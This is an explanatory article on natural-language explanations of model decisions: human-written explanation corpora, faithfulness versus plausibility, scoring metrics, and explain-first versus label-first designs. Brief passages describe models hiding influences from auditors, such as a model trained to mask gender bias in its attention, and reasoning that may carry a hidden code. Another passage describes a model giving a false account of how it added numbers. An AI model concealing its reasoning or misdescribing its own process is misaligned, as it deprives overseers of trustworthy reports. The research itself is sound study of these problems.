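# Natural-language explanations of classifier and agent decisions: how they are produced and tested

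## What a verbal explanation of a decision is, and what it can be good for

A natural-language explanation is free text that gives reasons for an AI system's decision, such as why a classifier gave a document a certain label or why a game-playing program moved left. Most such systems are neural networks, which make decisions by doing arithmetic on millions or billions of numbers. Nobody can read a reason directly off those numbers. A written explanation is easy to read, but it may not describe the arithmetic correctly, and much of the difficulty of the subject is in telling whether it does.

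Text classification means assigning a text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam. Natural language inference is a classification task on pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either. A man who leans over a pickup truck is touching a truck (entailment). A woman who stands behind a child on a swing may or may not be the child's mother (neutral). Suppose a classifier receives the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." It outputs contradiction and the explanation "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." A crowd worker wrote that explanation for the corpus of human-written explanations that Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues presented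 in *e-SNLI* (2018). Classifiers trained on that corpus produce similar sentences.

The other kind of decision is made by an agent, a program that acts repeatedly in an environment. At each step the agent receives a state, which describes the situation, and chooses an action according to a rule called its policy. In the arcade game Frogger, where a frog has to cross a busy road and a river, the state includes the positions of the frog, the cars and the logs, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), a network trained on players' spoken reasons produced rationales, which are explanations in the form a person would give. Its rationale for one move to the right was that there were cars to the left and in front, "so I needed to move to the right to avoid them." One agent that learned to play the game well used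 tabular Q-learning, in which a table holds an estimate of future reward for every state and action, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Nothing in such a table corresponds to needing or avoiding anything. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process." For the same move, a version of their generator with a view of the whole board gave a different but also plausible reason, that a more central position leaves more time to react.

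### Kinds of explanation

A highlight explanation marks the input words that mattered for the decision. For the pair about the stick, it might mark "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed". The marks are usually based on a score for each word. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several ways to obtain this score, one of which is to delete the word and measure how much the output changes. The reader of a highlight has to work out how the marked words are connected. Free text can state the connection and add knowledge found in neither sentence, here that holding a stick occupies a hand. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, chose to study free text partly for this reason. But free text is harder to test because it isn't part of the input. With a highlight, an evaluator can remove the marked words from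 the input and see whether the decision changes.

Explanations also differ in who or what writes them. A self-explanation comes from the same model that made the decision, as when a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer. The Frogger rationale comes from a second system, which translates the agent's state and action into words. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model is no better placed to explain itself than an outsider is, because it writes its explanation by the same process that produced the answer and has no access to information about that process. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) present evidence against this view in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They measured how much an explanation helps other models predict the explained model's answers to related questions, then swapped in explanations by models from other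 families that had given the same original answer. In all five model families, the self-explanations helped more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on a measure where the totals were about 30 to 36 percent. This small advantage suggests that models have some access to what drives their answers, and that most of the benefit does not require it.

Even when a second system has access to a model's internal state, readers may be unsure whether its explanation is correct. In a natural language autoencoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, one adapted copy of a language model describes in English an activation, the vector of numbers at one layer of the network. Another adapted copy turns the description back into a vector, and training rewards a close match with the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a close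 match shows only that the description holds enough information to pick out the right vector, and the description could still be false about what the vector does in the model. The developers also changed a description from a planned rhyme on "rabbit" to one on "mouse", shifted the model's activation by the difference between the corresponding vectors, and got a line ending in "mouse" about half the time. This is better evidence than the reconstruction score because it tests an effect on the model's behaviour.

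The last distinction is whether the decision or the explanation comes first. A predict-then-explain system draws the decision y from p(y | x), where x is the input, and then draws the explanation z from p(z | x, y). An explain-then-predict system draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z), so its decision can depend on the explanation. Chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before an answer, has this second form. Some designs give the part that decides only the explanation, without the input. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, warn that even this does not guarantee that the predictor uses the explanation's content. In natural language inference, for example, an explanation of the form "X implies Y" usually goes with entailment, so a predictor could learn to rely on the phrase and ignore the content.

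### Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

Plausibility is how convincing and sensible an explanation seems to people. It depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation whose technical terms impress a layperson, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the system's decision. A faithful explanation can still be false about the input, because if a classifier gets a pair wrong through a bad inference, the explanation will contain that inference. Usefulness is how far an explanation helps a particular person with a particular task, such as catching wrong labels. Sun calls this utility, and Herrewijnen and colleagues speak of actionability.

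Suppose a classifier outputs contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains the word "empty-handed", and never uses the premise. It labels the pair about the stick correctly. As an explanation of that label, the crowd worker's sentence about using hands is plausible and true of the two sentences, but entirely unfaithful. If the premise is changed to "An adult in black walks off with nothing in either hand", the right label becomes entailment. A reader who believed the explanation would expect the classifier to output entailment, but it would still output contradiction. The faithful explanation, "the hypothesis contains 'empty-handed'", would strike most readers as no reason at all, but it would let a developer find the fault. The sentence about hands is more useful to someone who only wants to know whether the original label is right, because it points to the conflict and the reader can check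 it immediately.

Classifiers can get many labels right by relying on words that merely correlate with them. Camburu and colleagues cite a system that distinguished texts on Christianity from texts on atheism with 94 percent accuracy, largely by using words in the message headers such as "Posting" and "Host", and a network that was given only the hypotheses from an inference dataset and still chose the right label 67 percent of the time, helped by words like "nobody" and "sleeping", which occur mostly in contradictions.

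Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the standard argument for separating plausibility from faithfulness. They first consider a generator trained on human-written explanations. Its explanations will tend to be plausible because it learns to produce what people would write, but nothing in the training makes them reflect what the classifier computed. They then describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because an implausible one would at least give the judge a reason to hesitate.

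A test of faithfulness cannot rely on people's ratings of an explanation, because a rater who already knew how the model decides would not need the explanation. It also cannot rely on comparison with the correct answer, because an explainer should be able to account for wrong decisions as well as right ones. Improved user performance is not a valid test either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the highlights that look better and make better decisions, although every highlight misrepresents what the model used.

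Some researchers still treat a plausible explanation as an accurate one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought and estimated that in 21.7 percent of them a central claim depends on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. One of their counterexamples comes from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. To add 36 and 59, the model combined something like a lookup table for rough sizes with more exact calculation. When the researchers asked how it had got the sum, it described carrying digits as children learn to do at school, which is a plausible explanation and a correct way to add, but not the method it had used.

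A single such case does not show that a model's explanations are worthless, and Jacovi and Goldberg think the habit of refuting methods by counterexample is unproductive. An explanation approximates a longer process, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. If faithful means faithful everywhere, every method fails and the test gives a builder no useful information. They propose to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between models, between tasks (good enough on film reviews but poor on question answering, for example) or between regions of the input space. This seems right for choosing among methods, but it is less reassuring about individual explanations. Mayne and colleagues, whose overall result favours self-explanations, also found that 5 to 15 percent of them, depending on the model, led all of their predicting models to the wrong answer.

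### Describing a decision and taking part in it

Siegel and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two properties. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model made the decision. It has causal faithfulness if, in addition, the decision depends on the text of the explanation. This requires the text to exist before the decision, so a predict-then-explain system cannot be causally faithful, however accurate its explanations are.

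To test explanatory faithfulness, an evaluator can change the input. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use the example of Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and ask about the motive. If a model answers "to be helpful" but switches to "to take credit" when the evaluator inserts "secretly" before "stayed", the inserted word caused the switch, and a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it. To test causal faithfulness, the evaluator changes the explanation instead. Barez and colleagues suggest replacing a step of the written reasoning with its negation. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant to it.

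Either property can occur without the other. The sentence "the hypothesis contains 'empty-handed'" describes the invented classifier exactly, even if someone writes it a week after the decision. Siegel and colleagues note that a model's answer could also depend on written reasoning whose words mean something different to the model than to a human reader, through gradual drift or a hidden code that training happened to favour. They add that stronger models may solve more and more tasks without needing to write anything down, so their answers will not depend on the text, though it may still be informative. They advise measuring the two properties separately.

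Definitions of faithfulness vary, so a faithfulness score means little without knowing which definition it uses. Barez and colleagues ask for causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness, though they relax soundness because an explanation can correctly report bad reasoning. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, requires that the reasoning and answer form a consistent argument and that changing the reasoning changes the reasoning or answer that follows. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) uses two definitions. The weaker one requires only that the written step and the answer agree with the correct chain, which can happen even if the answer was fixed in advance. The stronger one substitutes a different step and requires the answer to follow from it.

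### What a builder, an auditor and an end user need

A builder looking for faults needs explanatory faithfulness. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the system writes in its reasoning that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers reading that would look for a detection failure instead of a classification failure. An implausible explanation doesn't show where the fault is either. If an explanation attributes a film review's label to "the" and "a", then, as Lyu and colleagues observe, either the model really depends on those words or the explanation is wrong, and a builder cannot tell which without an independent measure of faithfulness. Causal faithfulness matters to a builder who wants to correct decisions by editing the reasoning that precedes them.

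An auditor also needs explanatory faithfulness, and in a stricter form, because the factor an explanation leaves out is often the one that matters. Siegel and colleagues hope that overseers could scan explanations for signs of racial or gender bias or deception. That works only if a bias that affects decisions also appears in the text; otherwise the auditor is reading what Cheah and colleagues call a "fabricated paper trail". The builder may even have a motive to leave the bias out. Lyu and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which researchers trained a model to keep its attention weights, which many people read as marking the important words, low on "he" and "she" while gender still influenced its predictions. A good average faithfulness score does not rule out this kind of omission.

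End users need useful explanations, and how faithful those must be depends on the task. The judge, or a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change, surely cannot act safely on an unfaithful explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can, which seems too strong for a reader who can check the stated reason against the material, as with the stick and the empty hands. They themselves recommend presenting self-explanations as arguments for a person to weigh, for instance by giving a doctor the clinical evidence for and against a diagnosis and leaving the decision to the doctor. The danger is that such a reader will be persuaded of a wrong answer, as happened in studies they cite where people found models' explanations convincing even when the answer was wrong. An explainer meant for end users must therefore be shown to help them reject bad answers as well as accept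 good ones.

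## Collecting human-written explanations and scoring against them

Researchers usually teach a model to explain by training it on explanations that people wrote, and often judge its output by comparing it with other human-written explanations. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations and found that people had produced the explanations in more than 90 percent of them. The annotators justify the correct label, and no classifier has to exist for them to do so. What they write therefore depends heavily on their instructions.

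### The e-SNLI protocol

Camburu and colleagues started from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of about 570,000 labeled sentence pairs. They hired 6,325 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each pair, a worker saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, and had to explain why the label was right.

Workers first highlighted the words that seemed essential. They had to highlight at least one word in the premise for entailment pairs, and at least one in each sentence for contradiction pairs. For neutral pairs, the browser let them highlight words only in the hypothesis, to keep them from confusing the two sentences.

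Next the worker wrote the explanation, using the highlighted words. Only half of them had to appear with their exact spelling, because a stricter rule might have forced ungrammatical sentences. The explanation also had to contain words the worker had not highlighted, to link the highlighted ones. The browser rejected any explanation that was shorter than three words or copied the premise or hypothesis.

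Workers were also instructed to focus on what was not obvious and skip whatever the two sentences had in common. An entailment explanation had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise. For neutral and contradictory pairs, one good reason was enough, since a single unsupported detail or conflict determines the label. Each explanation was supposed to make sense without the sentence pair, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women."

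Many workers took a shortcut by pasting the whole sentences into a template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral pairs or "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" for entailment. Camburu and colleagues listed such templates and searched the corpus for explanations within a few edits of one. This search matched 11 percent of all explanations, which workers then rewrote.

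e-SNLI has one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. Camburu and colleagues graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand, giving partial credit to those that included only some of the required reasons. The error rate was 9.62 percent overall, with 7.26 percent for neutral pairs, 9.38 percent for contradictions and 19.55 percent for entailment. The entailment rate was highest partly because workers, who had an incentive to be brief, often gave one reason where the pair needed several. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis is also little more than a shortened premise, so workers had almost nothing to explain and tended to repeat it. Generators trained on e-SNLI learn to imitate these flawed explanations along with the good ones.

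### Different instructions, different explanations

CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. One question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be: outside, park, roof, tree or air. Two teams collected explanations for the same 10,962 questions, and the two sets look very different.

The first corpus, CoS-E, comes from *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019). One worker per question saw the choices and the correct answer, highlighted relevant words, and wrote a brief reply to "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The browser rejected replies that were shorter than four words or copied from the question or the choices. The explanation for the frisbee question is "A frisbee floats on air."

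For ECQA, described in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021) hired an annotation firm. Annotators first wrote separate facts that supported the correct choice or ruled out the wrong ones, with at least one fact for every choice, and then turned the facts into a paragraph. Their frisbee explanation describes a plastic disc designed to skim through the air, adds that a frisbee can be outside or in a park at any time, and says the other options apply after play. ECQA explanations average 49.52 words, compared with 6.82 for CoS-E. According to *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), CoS-E text directly combines the question and the answer, while ECQA text adds background knowledge.

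CoS-E also has plain errors. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) reports that one worker wrote "health complications" to explain why "printer" was the answer to a question about filling something with ink. Another explanation, for a question about what a little girl thinks boys have (cooties), reads "american horror comedy film directed". Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that many explanations remained noisy after their checks. They also noticed that some workers explained an answer by eliminating the others, and took this as a sign that even people find the questions hard to reason about.

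Aggarwal and colleagues had three judges compare the two corpora on 100 questions. The judges preferred ECQA overall in 92.33 percent of comparisons and CoS-E in 0.33 percent. They preferred ECQA in 76 percent even on avoiding redundancy, where CoS-E's shorter text should have had an advantage. But one of the four criteria was whether the explanation refutes the wrong choices, which the CoS-E workers weren't asked to do. The refutations are also the weaker part of ECQA. In a separate check, judges gave full marks to 83.33 percent of the sets of supporting facts and 66.67 percent of the sets of refuting facts. Some refutations are empty, such as the remark that applying for a job "may not result in the other options."

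ComVE contains explanations of why a sentence makes no sense. It comes from a competition that Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020) describe in *SemEval-2020 Task 4*. One worker wrote a sensible statement ("John put a turkey into a fridge"), a nonsensical one ("John put an elephant into the fridge"), the reason why the second makes no sense, and two wrong reasons for a multiple-choice version of the task. Two other workers each wrote another correct reason, for variety. They had to use a single sentence, could not begin with "because", and could not simply insert "not" into the nonsensical statement.

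The organisers checked the items by hand and accepted only about 30 percent of those submitted in the first round. Even so, negative words such as "not" and "cannot" are about three times as common in the correct reasons as in the wrong ones in the training data, so a system can often pick the right reason by looking for a negation. In the development and test data, which were checked more carefully, the gap is about 40 percent.

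| Corpus | What the explanation is for | Items | Explanations per item | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | the label of a sentence pair | about 570,000 | 1 in training, 3 in validation and test | 9 to 18 words |
| CoS-E | the answer to a commonsense question | 10,962 (8,560 in the first version) | 1 | 7 words |
| ECQA | the same answers, and why the other choices are wrong | 10,962 | 1, plus a list of facts | 50 words |
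| ComVE | why a statement is nonsensical | 11,997 | 3 | 8 words |

Instructions to annotators matter just as much for highlight explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović use a film review that calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and ends with the reviewer refusing to waste more words on it. An annotator asked to mark enough evidence for the negative label can stop after "extraordinarily horrendous", while one asked to mark all the evidence will include the refusal. A model that marks only the refusal therefore gets no credit against the first annotator's highlights and some against the second's.

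A builder should also ask whether anyone needs the decisions that these corpora explain. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) finds no realistic application for CommonsenseQA or for the task of deciding which of two sentences is nonsensical, because people can already do both. For example, even a good explanation of why an elephant doesn't fit in a fridge cannot help anyone make a better decision.

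### Why word overlap is a poor score

The easiest way to score a generated explanation is to compare it with a human-written one, called the reference. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 developed for machine translation, measures how many of a text's words and short word sequences also occur in the references, with a penalty for texts that are too short.

Camburu and colleagues used the first two human explanations of each test pair as references. Their first generator scored 22.40, almost the same as the third human explanation, which scored 22.51. But when the researchers graded the generator's output for the first 100 test pairs by hand, only 34.68 percent of the explanations were correct among the 80 pairs where it had predicted the right label. A later model scored 27.58, five points above the human score, with 64.27 percent of its explanations correct.

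BLEU ranked the researchers' three models in the same order as the hand grading, so it may help compare rough versions of one system, but it doesn't measure whether any of them is good enough. It can also miss an error that ruins a sentence. One generated explanation had the right structure but claimed that "three firemen are putting out of a subway station", where "putting" should have been "coming". The researchers gave it zero, but nearly all of its words would have counted in its favour when BLEU compared it with a correct version.

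Abzianidze (2023), in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, suggests that a score that works tolerably for translation fails for explanations because a source sentence constrains a correct translation much more than a sentence pair constrains a correct explanation. Two people can give different reasons that are both right, or the same reason in words that hardly overlap. In the development set of e-SNLI, the longest explanation of a pair averages about 18 words and the shortest about 9.

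The ComVE competition shows that BLEU can also rank systems wrongly. Wang and colleagues had workers score 100 outputs per system from 0 (ungrammatical or unrelated) to 3 (a solid explanation). The system with the highest human score, 2.10, came eighth on BLEU, while the system that came fourth on BLEU was eleventh with the human raters, at 1.22. Human-written reasons scored 2.58. One team also tried returning the nonsensical sentence unchanged as the explanation, which got a BLEU score of 17.23, enough for fourth place among the 17 submissions.

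Scores that compare meaning instead of wording should be fairer to paraphrases. Aggarwal and colleagues tested five alternative scores against human judgement and chose the two that agreed best: STS-BERT, a trained network that estimates how similar two sentences are in meaning, and SPICE, which compares the objects and relations that the sentences mention. Both still assume that the reference contains the right reason, so a different but valid reason loses points. No similarity score can make up for a poor reference such as "health complications".

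Abzianidze notes that researchers who evaluate on e-SNLI sample 50 to 100 explanations and check them by hand, which is slow and hard to replicate. He proposes replacing free text with structured proofs that a program can check. That would solve the scoring problem but lose the readability that makes free text attractive to end users.

### Ratings by people and by models

Raters can judge an explanation without a reference explanation. Narang and colleagues showed each explanation to five people with the input and the predicted label, and asked whether the explanation supported the label. They counted an explanation as correct if most of the five said yes. They also put a question with a known answer into every batch of ten and discarded the batch if the rater got that question wrong.

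In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) compared the crowd-written corpora with explanations from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They gave GPT-3 the correct label and a handful of sample explanations, then asked three raters per item whether they preferred the model's explanation or the one in the corpus. When the samples came from the corpora, raters preferred the crowd's text for e-SNLI (63.6 percent to 24.8) and for ECQA (52.7 to 34.4), with the rest ties. When the researchers wrote the samples, raters were almost evenly split on ECQA (45.7 percent for GPT-3 and 44.5 for the crowd) and preferred the crowd's text by a smaller margin on e-SNLI (49.6 to 40.7). On CoS-E, raters preferred GPT-3's text by 78.9 percent to 7.2. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-3, so crowd-written text is no longer a sensible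 upper limit for how good a generated explanation can look to a rater.

The raters often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.2 and 0.5 in these comparisons. Only 46.3 percent of GPT-3's explanations for the commonsense questions, and 31.5 percent of those for the sentence pairs, were acceptable to all three raters. With this much disagreement, a difference of a few points between two explainers means little unless the sample is large.

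Wiegreffe and colleagues also studied what makes an explanation acceptable to raters by correlating scores for several properties with the overall verdict. Grammar had the strongest correlation (0.31), followed by generality (0.25), support for the label (0.22), factual accuracy (0.17) and new information (0.05). These correlations are all weak, so no single property accounts for the verdict. Still, it is worrying that approval was more closely related to grammar than to factual accuracy, and almost unrelated to new information. GPT-3's explanations were strong on grammar and contained less new information than those in ECQA or e-SNLI.

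Raters can also be asked a different question from the one the writers answered. The raters in this study often judged that ECQA explanations contained too much information. Wiegreffe and colleagues suspect this is because the raters weren't asked to consider why the other answers were wrong, which much of an ECQA explanation covers.

A model can do some of the rating. Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 write five explanations per item, and three raters gave each explanation a yes-or-no verdict. For 79.5 percent of the commonsense questions, at least one of the five satisfied all three raters. The researchers then trained a second model on the verdicts to pick the best candidate. People found its picks more acceptable than explanations from simpler methods, and better at supporting the label and adding information.

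A judge of this kind learns to predict approval, including the approval people give for things like good grammar. Prompting a general-purpose language model with a rubric avoids the training, but the judge still has to be validated, and ratings with an alpha of 0.3 are an unreliable standard for that. Testing the judge on explanations of known quality would be more informative. These could include the input sentence copied unchanged, a filled-in e-SNLI template, a fluent sentence with one false word, or a good explanation of the wrong label. If the judge rates these highly, its average agreement with people is no reason to trust it. The same test works for human raters.

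### Do models and people pick the same words?

With highlight explanations, humans and models choose from the same words, so their choices are simpler to compare. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares the words that language models select to explain their own answers with those that human annotators select. The latest version covers four small open models (Gemma3, Llama3, Qwen3 and Mistral) with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, then listed the words that supported its answer. For the first two tasks below, the researchers asked for words only when the answer was correct. They measured overlap with Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

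On single sentences from English film reviews, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The sentences average 18 words or word pieces and were written to express an opinion, usually in a few obvious words. Agreement was lower for some models on translated sentences, down to 0.31 for Mistral in Italian.

The second task was to find signs of forced labour in news articles, which average 945 words or word pieces. Agreement with the annotators varied by sign. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.41 for physical and sexual violence and from 0.21 to 0.48 for excessive overtime, where words such as "violence" or "hours" indicate the topic. It was lower, between 0.12 and 0.17, for abuse of vulnerability, which an article may only imply. Gemma3 had the lowest average classification score of the four models on these articles, yet it was one of the two that agreed best with the annotators.

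For the third task, the models had to judge claims about climate change against statements from Wikipedia and mark the words that supported or contradicted each claim. Kappa was 0.24 for Gemma3 and between 0.12 and 0.18 for the others. The three human annotators reached only 0.36 with each other, even though the researchers had instructed them personally. One claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, with no period or region given, and some of the Wikipedia statements mentioned bears without specifying which kind. When people agree this little, a model's low score may be due as much to the task as to the model.

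Brandl and Eberle also tested whether the selected words mattered to the models. They masked words in the film reviews and the labour articles, starting with the most influential in each selection, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. Masking the models' own selections had at least as much effect as masking the human ones, most clearly for the first 10 percent of the text. A model's selection can therefore differ from the annotators' and still be a better guide to what its answer depends on. Masking the most influential words first favours both selections, since it shows the largest effect each could have. The effect was weaker when the researchers masked the models' words in random order.

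### Why a human explanation is no ground truth for a model's reasons

None of the people who wrote these explanations was describing a model. e-SNLI gave its workers a label to justify. CoS-E asked its workers to explain a "predicted output", but showed them the correct answer instead of a system's prediction.

The problem is easiest to see when a classifier is wrong, because the reference then justifies a label that the classifier did not predict. In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes three young men in hoods standing in a quiet street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that three people in hoods pose for a picture. The correct label is entailment. Camburu and colleagues' first model predicted neutral, with the explanation that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean the men are posing. This scores zero as an explanation of the correct label. But it doesn't mention the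 camera, and Camburu and colleagues think the model got the label wrong because it missed that detail. If they are right, the explanation would help a developer find the fault, and training the model to match the reference would hide it.

Evaluators usually avoid explanations of wrong predictions. Camburu and colleagues graded explanations only where the predicted label was right. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the correct label to explain, because raters in pilot studies scored explanations lower when they disagreed with the prediction. Both methods are reasonable for measuring how well a model can justify a correct answer, but they exclude the errors that a builder or auditor most wants explained.

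Even when a classifier predicts the right label, its reason can differ from the crowd worker's, as with the invented classifier that relies only on the word "empty-handed". A generated explanation could then match the crowd worker's perfectly and still be unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore treat overlap between highlights and human annotation as a measure of plausibility only. Overlap measures only plausibility for free-text explanations too. An explanation that contradicts all three references for a pair probably gets something wrong about the two sentences, but it may still accurately describe how the classifier misread them.

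## Building a text classifier that explains its labels

A builder with a corpus such as e-SNLI can train a network to write explanations as well as labels, but must decide which comes first. Camburu and colleagues tried both orders in 2018 with recurrent networks, which read and write text one word at a time. Current models write far better explanations, but builders face the same choice in every later design, including when they prompt a language model.

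### Label first or explanation first

In the model that predicts first, an encoder turns the premise into a vector u and the hypothesis into a vector v. A classifier receives u, v, their absolute difference and their element-by-element product, and outputs a probability for each of the three labels. A decoder receives the same features and writes the explanation. The first word of the explanation is the label, which is the correct one during training and the classifier's prediction afterwards, so the decoder explains wrong predictions too.

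The classifier and the decoder learn together by minimising a joint loss:

L_total = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

Both terms are negative log-likelihoods, which are low when the network gives a high probability to the correct label or to the crowd worker's words. The explanation loss is a sum over all the words, so it is much larger than the label loss. The weight α keeps it from dominating. Camburu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on the validation data.

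To produce the explanation before the label, they trained two networks. The first generates an explanation from the sentence pair, without being given a label, and the second predicts the label from an explanation alone. In a second version, they added attention, which lets the decoder use individual words of the premise and hypothesis as it generates the explanation.

| Model | Label accuracy (%) | Correct explanations (%) |
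|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01 | none written |
| Label, then explanation | 83.96 | 34.68 |
| Explanation, then label | 81.59 | 49.80 |
| Explanation, then label, with attention | 81.71 | 64.27 |

Adding explanations to the label-first model barely lowered its accuracy, but most of the explanations were wrong. Explaining first lowered accuracy by about two points and gave much better explanations. About half of that improvement came with attention, which the label-first model lacked, so the change of order does not account for all of it. Camburu and colleagues also chose the label-first model's settings for label accuracy, and the other two models' settings for how well the models predicted the words of human explanations. The safest conclusion is that a network produces poor explanations when explanation is a side task.

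The explain-first design can work only if the explanation reveals the label. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, and it was correct for 96.83 percent of the test set. The second network therefore loses little accuracy without the sentence pair, and most of the full system's errors must come from the generated explanations. In other tasks, explanations may reveal the label less often. Even in natural language inference, the same explanation can fit two labels. "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and equally well why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

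The second network may reach 96.83 percent just by recognising stock phrases such as "X implies Y". Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argue that a generator must already have predicted entailment to write in the entailment style. In that case the system chooses the label before it writes the explanation, even though the explanation comes first in the output.

Camburu and colleagues also tested whether shortcuts that produce correct labels can produce correct explanations. They trained networks that saw only the hypothesis. On the first 100 test pairs, such a network got 66 labels right but scored only 6.83 out of 100 for its explanations, which could earn partial credit. Good explanations are therefore some evidence that a system has used both sentences. In the label-first model, however, the classifier could still rely on the hypothesis alone while the decoder used the premise to write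 a sensible reason.

### One explanation for every label

NILE deals with the problem of style by generating an explanation for every possible label. Kumar and Talukdar trained three copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, each on the human explanations for one label. For every sentence pair, the three copies generate one explanation each for entailment, contradiction and neutral. Another model, called the explanation processor, scores the labels from these texts, and the system outputs the highest-scoring label with its explanation. Because all three styles are always present, the processor can no longer identify the right label from style alone.

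Kumar and Talukdar describe three kinds of processor. The simplest scores each explanation separately, ideally according to whether it is true. Another gives each explanation a score V₁ for the evidence in favour of its claim and a score V₂ for the evidence against it, and combines them across labels. The score for contradiction, for example, is

log(exp V₁(contradiction text) + exp V₂(entailment text)).

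If the strongest argument for entailment is "A dog is a cat", its obvious falsehood is evidence for contradiction. The last kind reads the three texts as one sequence and can combine them in any way.

One version of NILE gives the processor only the explanations, and another also gives it the premise and hypothesis. The second version reintroduces a shortcut, because the processor could detect that a text is in the entailment style, work out from the two sentences whether entailment holds, and ignore the explanation's content. To discourage this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples in which the correct explanation has to score higher than entailment-style explanations taken from other pairs. They acknowledge that the processor may still learn other biases.

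NILE's main advantage is that a builder can test it by replacing one of the explanations and checking whether the label changes. Its main drawback is that it has to write one explanation per label, which takes much more computation for three hundred labels than for three. With three labels, at least two of the explanations also support a wrong label, so the generators learn to produce justifications for any label, correct or not.

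### Joint and separate models

Most later systems start from a pretrained language model instead of training a network from scratch. They differ in whether one model produces both the label and the explanation or two models divide the work, and in whether the model writing the explanation is given a label, which makes four possible arrangements.

| | Label in view | No label in view |
|---|---|---|
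| Separate models | A classifier predicts, and another model explains the label | One model explains the input, and another chooses a label from the explanation |
| One joint model | The model writes the label, then the explanation | The model writes the explanation, then the label |

Camburu and colleagues' label-first model is a single model that produces both the label and the explanation, and it conditions the explanation on the label. Their explain-first systems use separate models for the two tasks, and the explanation generator is not given a label. NILE also generates explanations with separate models, but conditions each one on a candidate label.

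A separate explainer that receives the label can be added to any existing classifier without changing its decisions. However, this arrangement has the weakest link between explanation and decision, because the explainer's only information about the classifier is its output. When a separate explainer writes without being given the label, the link is strongest if the second model predicts the label from the explanation alone, since the label then has to come from that text. This design lowers accuracy. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2021), found that such pipelines work less well on reasoning tasks that need free text than on tasks where an extract from the input is enough.

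A joint model uses the same weights to produce the label and the explanation, so both can draw on the same internal information, but they don't have to. Even when the model generates the explanation first, it still has access to the input and may predict the label without using the explanation.

### Prompting a language model

Builders can now often skip the training by listing and describing the labels in a prompt and asking a language model to choose one and give its reasons. This makes it a joint model, and the output format determines whether the label or the reasons come first. A builder should check that any worked examples in the prompt follow the same order as the instruction. In one template from *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026), the instruction asks for the answer first, but the examples put the explanation first.

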